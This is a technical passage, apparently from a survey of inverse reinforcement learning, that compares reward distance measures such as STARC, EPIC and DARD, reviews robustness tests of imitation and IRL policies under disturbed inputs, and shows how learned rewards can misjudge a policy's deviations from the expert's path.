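A reward function for a finite MDP is a list of numbers, one per transition, so an obvious measure of error is the Euclidean distance between the true and learned lists. Hong and colleagues use a similar measure, the squared distance between the parameters of the two reward functions. They avoid measuring error by performance because a learned reward may later be used in an unknown environment, and some environments amplify even tiny differences between the rewards. They acknowledge that a reward may not change smoothly with its parameters and suggest more robust measures for future work.

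Euclidean distance is problematic because it depends heavily on scale. In the corridor, the true reward $R$ has one entry of 10 for the door and five of −100 for falls, so its length is about 224. The rewards $R$ and $10R$ rank all policies identically but are about 2,000 apart, while $0.01R$ and $-0.01R$ rank them in opposite orders but are only about 4.5 apart. A robot trained on $-0.01R$ would step straight off the edge. Potential shaping causes a similar problem, since it can change every entry of a reward without changing how the reward ranks policies.

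### Building the STARC distance

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) solve this by standardising both rewards before comparing them. STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances. The version Skalse and Abate use in their work on IRL takes three steps.

Canonicalisation removes potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Among all the rewards that differ from $R$ only by these two changes, it picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, $c(R)$. Normalisation then removes scale by dividing $c(R)$ by its length, which gives $s(R)$. If $c(R)$ is zero everywhere, it stays as it is. The last step takes half the Euclidean distance between the results:

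$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert_2$$

Two lists of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so halving keeps the distance between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a robot makes a single decision, and then the episode ends. Its reward is 10 for going through the door, 0 for staying put and −100 for stepping off the edge. The learned reward is the same except that stepping off the edge gives −1. Potential shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards here, so canonicalisation amounts to subtracting their average from each.

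| | Door | Stay | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| after canonicalisation | 40 | 30 | −70 |
| after normalisation | 0.465 | 0.349 | −0.814 |
| Learned reward | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| after canonicalisation | 7 | −3 | −4 |
| after normalisation | 0.814 | −0.349 | −0.465 |

The normalised rewards are 0.854 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.43. That is a large error for two rewards with the same best action. Most of the error comes from staying put, which is nearly as good as the door under the true reward but nearly as bad as falling under the learned one.

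Finding the shortest equivalent reward is difficult in a large environment. Skalse and colleagues offer an alternative canonicalisation called value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\pi$ can be any fixed policy, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method can estimate its value function from samples. The right-hand side is the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ from the performance difference identity, so this version compares two rewards by the advantages they give single actions. In the example, the advantages over a robot that chooses at random are again 40, 30 and −70.

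### What a STARC distance guarantees

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete. Soundness gives an upper bound on regret. For a given environment, there is a constant $U$ such that, for all rewards and all policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

Completeness gives a lower bound on the worst case. There is a constant $L > 0$ such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$ has a regret of at least

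$$L \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

Since expected return is $\eta^\pi \cdot R$, each reward defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures. If the true and learned rewards point in different directions, some change of policy increases expected return under one and decreases it under the other. The possible loss grows with the angle between them.

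In the one-decision example, a robot that always stays put has a return of 0 under both the learned and the true reward. A robot that falls ten times out of eleven and otherwise uses the door also has a return of 0 under the learned reward, but its true return is −90. True returns range from −100 to 10, so the worst-case regret is 90, or 82% of the range. Using the door is still the best policy under the learned reward, so the error matters only when someone uses that reward to judge other policies, such as one with a run-time fault.

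A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A trivial reward, under which all policies have the same return, is 0.5 away from any non-trivial one. Skalse and Abate's formula gives a distance of $\sin(\theta/2)$ between two non-trivial rewards, where $\theta$ is the angle between the canonicalised rewards. Orthogonal rewards are therefore about 0.71 apart, although Skalse and Abate describe the distance as approximately 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two unrelated rewards in a large environment are usually close to orthogonal, so their distance should also be about 0.71.

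### EPIC and DARD

The older distance EPIC, short for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison", comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It canonicalises a reward by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

where $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, the result does not depend on potential shaping, positive scaling or constant shifts.

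The formula doesn't use the transition function, so it can include impossible transitions, such as a jump from cell 1 of the corridor to cell 5. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, because such a transition might become possible in another environment. They also prove a bound on the regret of using the best policy for $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$:

$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

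The constant $K$ is at least 1 and grows if the chosen transitions poorly cover those of the two policies. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor multiplying the reward's size is at least 160, so the bound is very loose unless the EPIC distance is tiny.

EPIC predicted training success well in a maze task where a point has to get around a wall. Gleave and colleagues measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward using transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. The distance was 0.026 for a reward learned by regression and 0.057 for one learned from preference comparisons. Policies trained on these rewards had true returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. The distances for two versions of AIRL were 0.40 and 0.89, and new policies trained on those rewards had true returns of −27 and −31.

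Skalse and Abate object that EPIC is sensitive to S'-redistribution. On the slippery floor, where a forward step succeeds half the time, suppose one reward adds 1,000 for success and subtracts 1,000 for slipping, and another does the reverse. The expected reward of a step is the same under both, so they rank all policies identically. But EPIC compares rewards on individual transitions, where these two are almost opposite, so the EPIC distance between them is large. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance between such rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1. Both rewards produce the same policy under a Boltzmann or MCE model, so with EPIC as the measure, even unlimited data and a correct behavioural model would not guarantee a small error.

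This objection is decisive if the learned reward will be used in the environment where the algorithm learned it. It is weaker if the environment may change, because the two rewards would lead to different behaviour on a dry floor. STARC distances apply only to a particular transition function and discount rate. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and all policies have the same return.

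*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes the "dynamics-aware reward distance" (DARD) as a compromise. EPIC's random states often lie outside the data from which an algorithm learned its reward, where the reward may be inaccurate. DARD instead draws the next states from the transition function, starting from $s$ and $s'$. Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD because it has no proven regret bound and can still depend on impossible transitions. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that both give 0 for every possible transition, and differ only on impossible ones, still have a positive DARD distance.

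They also tested how well these distances track regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions.

| | STARC | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the transition function | yes | no | yes |
| Ignores shaping and positive scaling | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores S'-redistribution | yes | no | no |
| Upper bound on regret | relative to the range of returns | relative to the size of the reward | none proven |
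| Lower bound on worst-case regret | yes | no | not in every environment |
| Correlation with regret | 0.856 (with VAL) | 0.778 | 0.782 |

STARC did better, but not by a wide margin, and the experiment measured regret only for optimal policies. Estimates are also much less reliable in continuous environments. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues used a version that isn't halved, so it ranges from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, where the correct value is 0, and 1.71 between two opposite rewards, where it is 2. The estimates still put the tested rewards in the expected order, so they can show which of several learned rewards is closest to the true one, but not how close it is.

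### Correlation between true and predicted returns

A less demanding test is to collect trajectories, calculate each one's return under both rewards and plot one against the other. Gleave and colleagues turn the correlation $\rho$ of these returns into a distance, again $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which they call episode return correlation (ERC). A high correlation means that predicted returns rise and fall with true returns on the sampled trajectories. This is useful evidence about whether a fixed learned reward scores deviating behaviour correctly, but it doesn't show whether the same deviations in the demonstrations would have led to a different reward.

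Correlation ignores the size of losses. With the faulty sensor in cell 4, nine runs in ten reach the door, with a return of 6.56 under both rewards. The others end in a fall, with a true return of −72.9 and a predicted return of −0.73 if the learned penalty is 1. With only two outcomes, the points lie on a straight line and the correlation is exactly 1, even though the learned reward understates the average loss by a factor of eleven. The slope of the line would show the error if the two rewards use the same scale.

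The correlation between true and predicted returns also depends on the mix of trajectories in the sample. Suppose half the runs are good and half are bad, with average returns of 10 and 0 under both the true and learned rewards, and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Even if true and predicted returns are unrelated within each group, the overall correlation is 0.96. The learned reward can then be used to distinguish an expert from a beginner, but not to judge which of two good runs is better, which is necessary for monitoring small deviations.

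Random starting states can also distort the ERC distance, because potential shaping shifts each trajectory's return by an amount that depends on where it starts. Large shifts can hide the real differences between returns. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues found an ERC distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

Finally, a correlation reflects only the states in the sample. For the maze task, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true one except near a single distant state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. On expert trajectories, which almost never go there, the ERC distance between Mirage and the true reward was below 0.00001. But a policy trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for one trained on the true reward. The EPIC distance was also close to zero on expert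 data, at 0.00005, but rose to 0.40 when the data mixed expert and random behaviour.

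## Tests on deep policies learned from demonstrations

In most experiments on deep policies, meaning policies that are neural networks, researchers disturb what a trained policy observes and record how much true return it loses or how many tasks it fails. They do not examine the learned reward. A policy that copes with new situations may still fail when a familiar one changes slightly, so IRL may do poorly on these tests even if it generalises better than behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as the more generalisable of the two because a cloned policy can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, while IRL looks for the features that explain what the expert did.

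### Atari policies

The most direct comparison comes from a series of short workshop papers from 2022 and 2023. In *Spectral Robustness Analysis of Deep Imitation Learning*, Korkmaz tested policies on the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games, and found that those trained in the ordinary way on the game's own reward were more robust than deep IRL policies. *Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that ordinarily trained policies are also more robust to small input changes designed to mislead the policy, both than deep IRL policies and than deep imitation policies, which copy the expert without learning a reward.

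The abstracts give no scores and do not specify the algorithms, the size of the disturbance or the share of states affected. They support a ranking, but not an estimate of how much return a deep IRL policy loses when its actions change in 1% of the states it visits. Korkmaz presented another abstract almost unchanged under several titles, including *Robustness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It describes a comparison of the input patterns that the two kinds of policy rely on, but gives no result. One researcher did all of this work, so it is best to count it as a single line of evidence.

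The ranking has several possible explanations. The learned reward might be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Or the reward might be fine, but the policy trained on it might have had less practice at recovering from mistakes, a less suitable network or a lower score to begin with. Korkmaz's work concentrates on the input patterns, which she calls non-robust features.

### Non-robust features

A non-robust feature is an input pattern that helps predict the right action in the training data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Suppose a game screen has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and in the expert's recordings the screen happens to be 1% brighter when the expert moves up than when the expert moves down. Each pixel has random noise of about 10%, so a single pixel is almost useless for predicting the action. But if the noise is independent between pixels, the noise in their average is only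 $10\%/\sqrt{7056} \approx 0.12\%$, so average brightness separates the two cases by more than eight standard deviations. A network trained to predict the expert's action is therefore likely to use average brightness.

Making every pixel 1% darker now turns "up" into "down", although a person would barely notice it. Random changes of 1% per pixel mostly cancel and move the average by only about 0.01%, so they have almost no effect. The ball's position is a much more robust feature, because moving the ball changes a few pixels by a large amount.

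Learning from demonstrations could plausibly make this problem worse. A cloned policy is trained to predict the expert's action and can use any pattern that helps. A skilled expert visits a narrow range of situations, in which many accidental patterns hold. An agent that learns by trial and error also visits the states that follow its mistakes, where some of those patterns no longer hold. This explanation would fit Korkmaz's ranking, but the abstracts describe no test of it.

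Trial and error doesn't remove non-robust features, however. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for them in policies trained on the true reward in four Atari games. For each state, she calculated the direction of image change that most quickly moves the policy away from its preferred action. She then combined the states from ten episodes to find the single direction $u_S$ to which the policy is most sensitive overall. If $L_S(u)$ is the average squared sensitivity in the states $S$ to a change in direction $u$, then

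$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{L_S(u_{S'})}{L_S(u_S)}$$

compares two sets of states. A value of 1 means that the direction found in $S'$ is just as effective in $S$ as the one found there, and 0 means that it has no effect.

Two undisturbed runs of the same policy gave 0.99 in Freeway and 0.77 in Road Runner, so in these games the policy has the same weakness in most of the situations it encounters. In Pong the figure was only 0.49. Blurring the screen lowered the figures to 0.27 in Freeway, 0.25 in Road Runner and 0.08 in Pong, so the policy was then sensitive to quite different patterns. A test with one kind of disturbance may therefore miss weaknesses that another kind exposes.

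Korkmaz also examined policies trained with a method meant to guarantee robustness. These policies still had non-robust features, but these were concentrated in different parts of the screen than in ordinary policies. In Road Runner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied much more from state to state, with sudden jumps. A policy can therefore look stable on average and still be highly sensitive in certain states, which matters when behaviour departs from the expert's in only a few states. However, a jump in sensitivity does not lower the return if it occurs where a wrong action would do no harm.

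In the 2023 paper that introduced the impact measure, Korkmaz found that sensitive directions are common and that ordinary image changes, such as blurring, rotation and compression, can reveal them without any access to the policy. These changes damaged performance more than deliberate attacks did. Policies trained to resist attacks were more vulnerable to the changes than policies with ordinary training.

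### Robot arms with disturbed camera images

Experiments on behaviour cloning report named algorithms and success rates, which the Atari abstracts do not. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods on simulated robot tasks. None of the five methods learns a reward function. The simplest, vanilla behaviour cloning, maps an observation directly to an action. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and can represent several different good actions. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores candidate actions and picks the best. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of actions. VQ-BET uses a transformer to choose among learned action patterns.

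Kalra and colleagues added one fixed pattern to every camera image while the trained policy was running. They tested three tasks from an existing benchmark: lifting a cube, moving a can to another bin, and fitting a square nut onto a rod. When they designed the pattern with full access to the policy, average task success fell by at least 65%. Patterns designed for a different algorithm reduced success by up to 88% on the cube task, 99% on the can task and 100% on the nut task.

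An earlier version of the paper, which also included a task called Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block to a target), breaks the results down by method. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 6.25% of its range. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Method | Cube, undisturbed | Cube, random pattern | Cube, targeted pattern | Push-T, undisturbed | Push-T, random pattern | Push-T, targeted pattern |
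|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla cloning | 94 | 96 | 0 | 65 | 60 | 10 |
| LSTM-GMM | 98 | 84 | 0 | 69 | 61 | 9 |
| IBC | 77 | 80 | 71 | 72 | 64 | 57 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 89 | 82 | 25 |
| VQ-BET | 100 | 98 | 0 | 62 | 55 | 8 |

As in the brightness example, targeted patterns did more harm than random ones. Random patterns usually did little harm, although one cut LSTM-GMM's success rate on the nut task from 82% to 36%. Targeted patterns reduced the success rates of four of the five methods to zero on the easiest task. Even when these patterns were limited to about 1.5% of the pixel range, every method except IBC lost a substantial share of its successes.

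Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC and Diffusion Policy resist interference better because they select actions partly at random. The evidence for this is mixed. Interference cut Diffusion Policy's success rate on the cube task from 100% to 0%. IBC held up on that task, but even without interference it succeeded only 7% of the time on the can task and 3% on the nut task. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about IBC on Push-T. Under a pattern designed for IBC, one gives a success rate of 57% and another gives 14%.

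How well a pattern transfers between policies is evidence of where the weakness comes from. The five methods have different loss functions but use the same type of image-processing network. On the cube task, the pattern designed for vanilla cloning also reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate to zero, but Diffusion Policy still succeeded every time. On the can task, it cut Diffusion Policy's success rate to 42%. A pattern designed for the cube task lowered success on the can task by 40% for LSTM-GMM and 45% for Diffusion Policy, but did not lower it for VQ-BET. Larger image networks gave some protection, but on Push-T the patterns designed for the smaller networks still reduced the success of all five methods.

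At least part of the weakness therefore seems to come from the images and how the networks process them, not from the imitation method. If so, a deep IRL policy with the same image network would probably have the same weakness, however good its reward. This is a guess based on cloned policies, because Kalra and colleagues did not test any IRL method.

### Predicted driving paths

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does include IRL in its comparison. It covers three models trained on recordings from road intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany: a simple cloning network, a cloning transformer and a version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL uses the same kind of adversarial training as AIRL, but its classifier is not structured to yield a reusable reward. The GAIL policy had the same network as the simple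 cloning model, so differences between those two should mostly reflect how they were trained.

Each model received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users, and predicted the car's path over the next 20 steps. The researchers ran the models live on a test vehicle but never let them steer. They measured how far the predicted path was from the car's actual path, on average and at the last step.

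Without interference, the average and final errors both stayed below 0.08 for every model at every crossing. Mohan and colleagues then altered the input numbers by up to 0.05 each. A disturbance calculated in one step increased the average error by about 1.0 to 1.5 metres and the final error by 1.8 to 2.9 metres. A disturbance refined over ten steps often added more than 5 metres to the final error, and nearly 8 metres in the worst cases. The ten-step disturbance affected the simple cloning network most. Under the one-step disturbance, the GAIL model had a slightly smaller average error than the others, but only at some crossings. Mohan and colleagues conclude that this kind of training provides no systematic robustness.

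These results are weak evidence about IRL in general. All three models learned to reproduce the recorded paths with the same supervised loss, and the GAIL model only added the classifier's signal to it, so their similar weaknesses are unsurprising. The disturbances were also larger than they sound, because the researchers applied the same limit to every number regardless of its unit. For a distance in metres, 0.05 is five centimetres. For the curvature of the lane, if it is measured in inverse metres, 0.05 turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A model that predicts a turn on such a road may be correct.

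The experiment also did not measure returns. A final error of 8 metres along an empty lane may be harmless, while an error of one metre towards a cyclist could be fatal. The predictions did not control the car, so the experiment could not show whether a model would recover from a bad prediction or drift further away.

### From a changed input to a changed action

All these experiments change a policy's observations, whereas a run-time deviation is a change in its actions. The same input change may alter every action of one policy and none of another's. By the performance difference identity, the loss then depends on which actions change and how much each change adds to it. A success rate combines the effect of the input on the actions and the effect of the actions on the loss into one number.

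In the five-cell corridor, a small loss of return can hide a large effect on the robot's decisions. A smudge on the camera that makes the robot wait half the time in cell 4 changes its actions there five times as often as the faulty sensor did, but lowers its return by only 0.60, compared with 7.95 for the sensor. Kalra and colleagues noticed something similar between tasks. They describe lifting a cube as more forgiving of wrong movements than the harder tasks, where the same kind of disturbance usually did more damage.

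Most of the tests also disturb the policy for longer than a small deviation would. The pattern in the robot experiments was present in every image, so the policy never had a clean image to help it recover. That may be why Diffusion Policy did so badly on the cube task even though it carries out several actions before taking in a new image. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) analyses this practice, together with adding exploratory data to the demonstrations, as a remedy for errors that compound over time, which is a different problem from a disturbance that returns with each new image. None of these robot or driving tests restricted the disturbance to critical states, so Lin and colleagues' Atari experiment, in which disturbing a quarter of the time steps was enough, remains the better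 guide to brief interference.

Compounding errors can also make a policy fail without any non-robust features. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that the errors of smooth, deterministic imitators can grow exponentially even when the dynamics are stable, so a slight disturbance may start a drift that keeps growing. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter would have to record how much the disturbance changes each action and then, in separate runs, apply changes of that size directly to the actions. *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) did part of this by testing sensory and physical disturbances separately. Its method was more robust to both than other imitation methods.

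### Fragile policies and wrong rewards

Korkmaz (2024) found non-robust features in policies that had learned from the true reward, so a fragile IRL policy is not proof that the algorithm inferred the wrong reward. A smudge on the camera can make a corridor robot step off the edge even if its learned reward penalizes falls correctly. A robot whose learned reward is badly wrong about falls may also walk steadily to the door under every disturbance.

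Non-robust features can also get into the reward. A neural network reward that takes images as input may assign a higher value to bright screens for the same accidental reason that a policy moves up in response to one. In IQ-Learn the two problems are hard to separate, because the policy and the reward come from the same soft Q-function. An input change that affects the action values will usually also change the reward calculated from that input. A reward calculated from undisturbed images may still be correct, so it matters whether a monitor and the policy it checks use the same camera.

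One way to isolate a learned reward is to hold it fixed, change the environment and retrain the policy. *MAVRL* (2026) does this for rewards learned from several types of feedback. In small grid worlds where actions became less reliable, performance deteriorated quickly with imitation and with rewards learned from a single type of feedback, while rewards learned from a combination kept average returns higher. Because the policies train in the changed environment, a low return is more likely to reflect a bad reward than a policy that never adapted, though it could still reflect bad training.

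*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also removes that possibility by calculating the best policy for each learned reward exactly in RecSim, a simulated recommendation system small enough to make this possible. The experimenters made each task's preferred genre harder to recommend, which pushed the new policies into situations that were rare in the demonstrations. They then compared the policies' true returns with the best possible ones. For every 10-percentage-point increase in visits to these rare situations, policies based on IQ-Learn's reward lost 17.1 points of normalised return, and those based on another method, GenPQR, lost 17.6. The paper's own method, LowRank, showed no clear decline, with an estimated gain of 2.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

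Here the loss comes from the reward, since the planner makes no mistakes and nobody disturbs the policy's input. The result also depends on the choice of environment. In two other tasks, one set in four connected rooms and the other on a highway, ordinary demonstrations already covered the features that determine the reward, and plausible changes to the environment did not push the policies clearly beyond what the demonstrations covered. RecSim was chosen because such changes do push policies clearly beyond the demonstrations there.

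## What the learned reward predicts when a policy leaves the expert's path

An IRL algorithm infers rewards from the expert's choices, so its only evidence about a state the expert never visits is that the expert did not go there. If the expert acts optimally, this sets an upper limit on the state's reward, because a detour through it cannot yield more total reward than the path the expert took. It sets no lower limit, so an optimal expert in the five-cell corridor does not reveal whether the reward for a fall is −1 or −100.

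Suppose someone uses a fixed learned reward $\hat R$ to judge a deviating policy $\pi'$. Since expected return is the dot product of occupancy and reward, the error in the predicted return is

$$\hat J(\pi') - J(\pi') = \eta^{\pi'} \cdot (\hat R - R)$$

The prediction is good if $\pi'$ spends little time in states where the learned reward is wrong, or if the errors happen to cancel.

### The 100-step corridor with a learned reward

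In the 100-step corridor where a wrong action ends all reward, a robot with a 1% error rate has a true return of 62.8. Suppose an algorithm has learned a reward of 1 for each step on the path and 0.9 for each step off it. Staying on the path is still the best policy, so this reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. But a robot that leaves the path after $n$ steps has a true return of $n$ and a predicted return of

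$$n + 0.9\,(100 - n) = 90 + 0.1n$$

On average, the predicted return is 96.3. Someone monitoring the robot would expect a loss of less than 4% when the true loss is 37%. Other off-path values fit the same demonstrations and give very different predictions:

| Learned reward per off-path step | Predicted return | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 96.3 | 3.7 |
| 0 (the true value) | 62.8 | 37.2 |
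| −10 | −309.6 | 409.6 |

With a value of 0.9, the predicted return is a linear function of the true return, so the two correlate perfectly and the correlation does not reveal the error. A measure based on policy ordering would not reveal it either, because the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by 0.1 and shifted by 0.9, and so ranks all policies correctly. The normalised loss is also correct, at 37% (3.7 out of a possible range of 10). The error matters only to someone who needs the absolute size of the loss, for example to decide whether a repair is worth its cost.

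The error also depends on how long the robot stays off the path. If it returns after a single step, its true return is 99 and its predicted return is 99.9, so the prediction is off by 0.9 instead of 33.5.

A more serious error is possible if there are two places to stray to. Suppose each step in the region on the left has a true reward of 0 and each step in the region on the right has a true reward of 0.5, but the algorithm has learned 0.5 for the left and 0 for the right. Both learned values are below 1, so the expert is still optimal. Now compare two robots that each have a 1% error rate, one of which always strays to the left and the other always to the right:

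| Robot | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Strays to the left | 62.8 | 81.4 |
| Strays to the right | 81.4 | 62.8 |

Anyone who used the learned reward to choose between the two robots would pick the worse one, and rescaling the reward can't fix this because the order is wrong. Yet over an equal mix of runs from both robots, true and predicted returns have a correlation of about 0.63. Runs that stay on the path longer have higher returns under both rewards, and this outweighs the learned reward's errors in ranking robots that leave in different directions at the same step.

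Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove a similar point with an even smaller example in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. An agent chooses once between three actions, each leading to a different state. The expert always takes the first action. A learned reward of 1 for the state this leads to and 0 for the other two makes the expert optimal. It also gives the other two actions the same predicted return, although their true returns can be arbitrarily far apart.

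A noisy expert provides more information, but mostly about mistakes that lose little reward. Suppose the corridor's expert is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and leaving the path ends all reward. On the last step, where leaving loses a reward of 1, the expert leaves about 27% of the time. With ten steps to go, it leaves about once in 22,000 decisions, and it practically never leaves in the first half of the corridor. If a region can be entered only from the first half, no realistic number of recordings would show what it is like.

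### What AIRL, f-IRL and IQ-Learn assume about unvisited states

Three well-known deep IRL algorithms from 2017 to 2021 treat unvisited states differently. Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL can recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state and the environment is "decomposable". Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and an environment is decomposable if every pair of states is linked, directly or through a chain of links. In such an environment, a learned reward that depends only on the state cannot contain hidden potential shaping, because the shaping potential would have to be equal in all states that can follow the same state, and the links would then make it equal everywhere.

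The theorem also requires the soft Q-function under the learned reward to match the true one for every action in every state, apart from a term that depends only on the state. This premise is harder to satisfy. To check it off the expert's path, an algorithm would need to know how the expert chooses between actions there, and the demonstrations do not contain that information.

Fu and colleagues' most successful test of reward recovery avoided this problem. They used small environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random transitions, in which the expert probably reached every state eventually. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped version of it, and a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than random under new transitions.

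In a harder test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy. With AIRL's state-only reward, the new policy turned the ant round and made it crawl on its hind legs, for a true return of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. Some of the gap may come from errors in the reward for postures that the healthy ant never adopted, although the experiment can't separate these from difficulties in training. Restricting the reward to states also lowered AIRL's return on an ordinary imitation task with a running robot called HalfCheetah, from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

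*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) relies on the same decomposability condition. Its algorithm alternates between training a policy on the current reward and adjusting the reward so that the policy visits each state about as often as the expert does. The adjustment uses the learner's trajectories (in practice mixed with the expert's) and favours those that pass through states the expert visits more often than the learner. The reward of an off-path state should therefore change little once the learner stops going there. It will be low enough to keep the learner away, but not necessarily as low as the true reward.

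Ni and colleagues tested the reward learned by f-IRL by training new policies on it from scratch. When the reward was learned from one demonstration, these policies achieved 82% to 102% of the expert's true return on four simulated robots. An older maximum-entropy method did about as well, with 79% to 96%. AIRL performed poorly in their experiments despite extensive tuning. On the disabled ant, f-IRL's reward led to a return of 141.1 and the maximum-entropy reward to 145.5, both less than half the return achieved with the true reward.

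Retraining is a demanding test in one respect, because a new policy starts far from the expert's path and the reward has to guide it there. But it checks only the final policy. Both wrong rewards in the 100-step corridor would pass, since each makes staying on the path the best policy. A score of 100% would therefore not show that the reward distinguishes mild deviations from severe ones.

IQ-Learn penalises the size of rewards to keep them from growing without limit, but it averages this penalty only over the expert's states and actions. When it learns from recordings alone, its objective contains Q-values only for recorded states and the states that directly follow them, so the values of all other states depend on how the neural network generalises. When the learner can also act in the environment, the objective includes the states it visits.

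IQ-Learn can help a policy recover from an unfamiliar state. Garg and colleagues built a 100-step task in which the agent is sent at random to one of two states, and gave the algorithms a single demonstration that contained only one of them. Behaviour cloning earned about 54 out of 100 because it had learned nothing about the other state. IQ-Learn earned 100 because its objective takes the dynamics into account, so the policy learned which action leads back to where the expert had been. That is the right action in the unvisited state, but finding it does not reveal the state's true reward. In a 100-step corridor with no way back, the same reasoning would not help estimate the loss.

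Garg and colleagues also report how well the learned rewards correlate with the true ones:

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the correlation is between total rewards per episode. On the same measure, GAIL reached 0.90 and SQIL, another imitation method, reached 0.72. The test description mentions ten expert demonstrations but doesn't specify which trajectories were used to compute the correlation, and its interpretation depends on them. If they were mostly runs by a good policy, they contain little evidence about off-path rewards. If the runs ranged from beginner to expert, a high correlation is easy to achieve, as the earlier example with good and bad runs showed. The correlation for Pong is also close to the 0.63 of the corridor reward that confuses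 the two regions, so it can't rule out a similar fault in IQ-Learn's reward, though there may not have been one.

### Lowering rewards away from the demonstrations

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, start from the assumption that whatever the expert does often is good. For each state and action, a neural network estimates how often the expert will go on to encounter various features, and the size of this estimate serves as the reward. The network learns from recordings alone, without a competing policy. Since neural networks tend to overestimate values for unfamiliar inputs, the method also creates artificial bad examples. It adds random noise to recorded states and actions and trains the network to give the result a reward of

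$$\hat R(\tilde s, \tilde a) = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{distance from the original}}{\sigma^2}\right)\hat R(s,a)$$

where $\tilde s$ and $\tilde a$ are the noisy versions of $s$ and $a$, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the reward falls.

Azad and colleagues then added increasing amounts of noise to expert trajectories from Relocate, a simulated robot-hand task, and calculated their predicted returns. Without the artificial examples, the corrupted trajectories had almost the same predicted return as the originals, and even heavy noise lowered it only modestly. This is the 0.9 problem from the corridor, occurring in a trained network. With the artificial examples, the predicted return dropped at the first noise level and then fell steeply as the noise increased.

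A monitor would need the drop to notice a deviation, but the drop's size depends on $\sigma$, which the designer chooses. The method does not distinguish a harmless departure from an equally large harmful one. Azad and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward can still be too high far from the demonstrations, and they recommend the method mainly for learning from fixed data, where the policy explores little.

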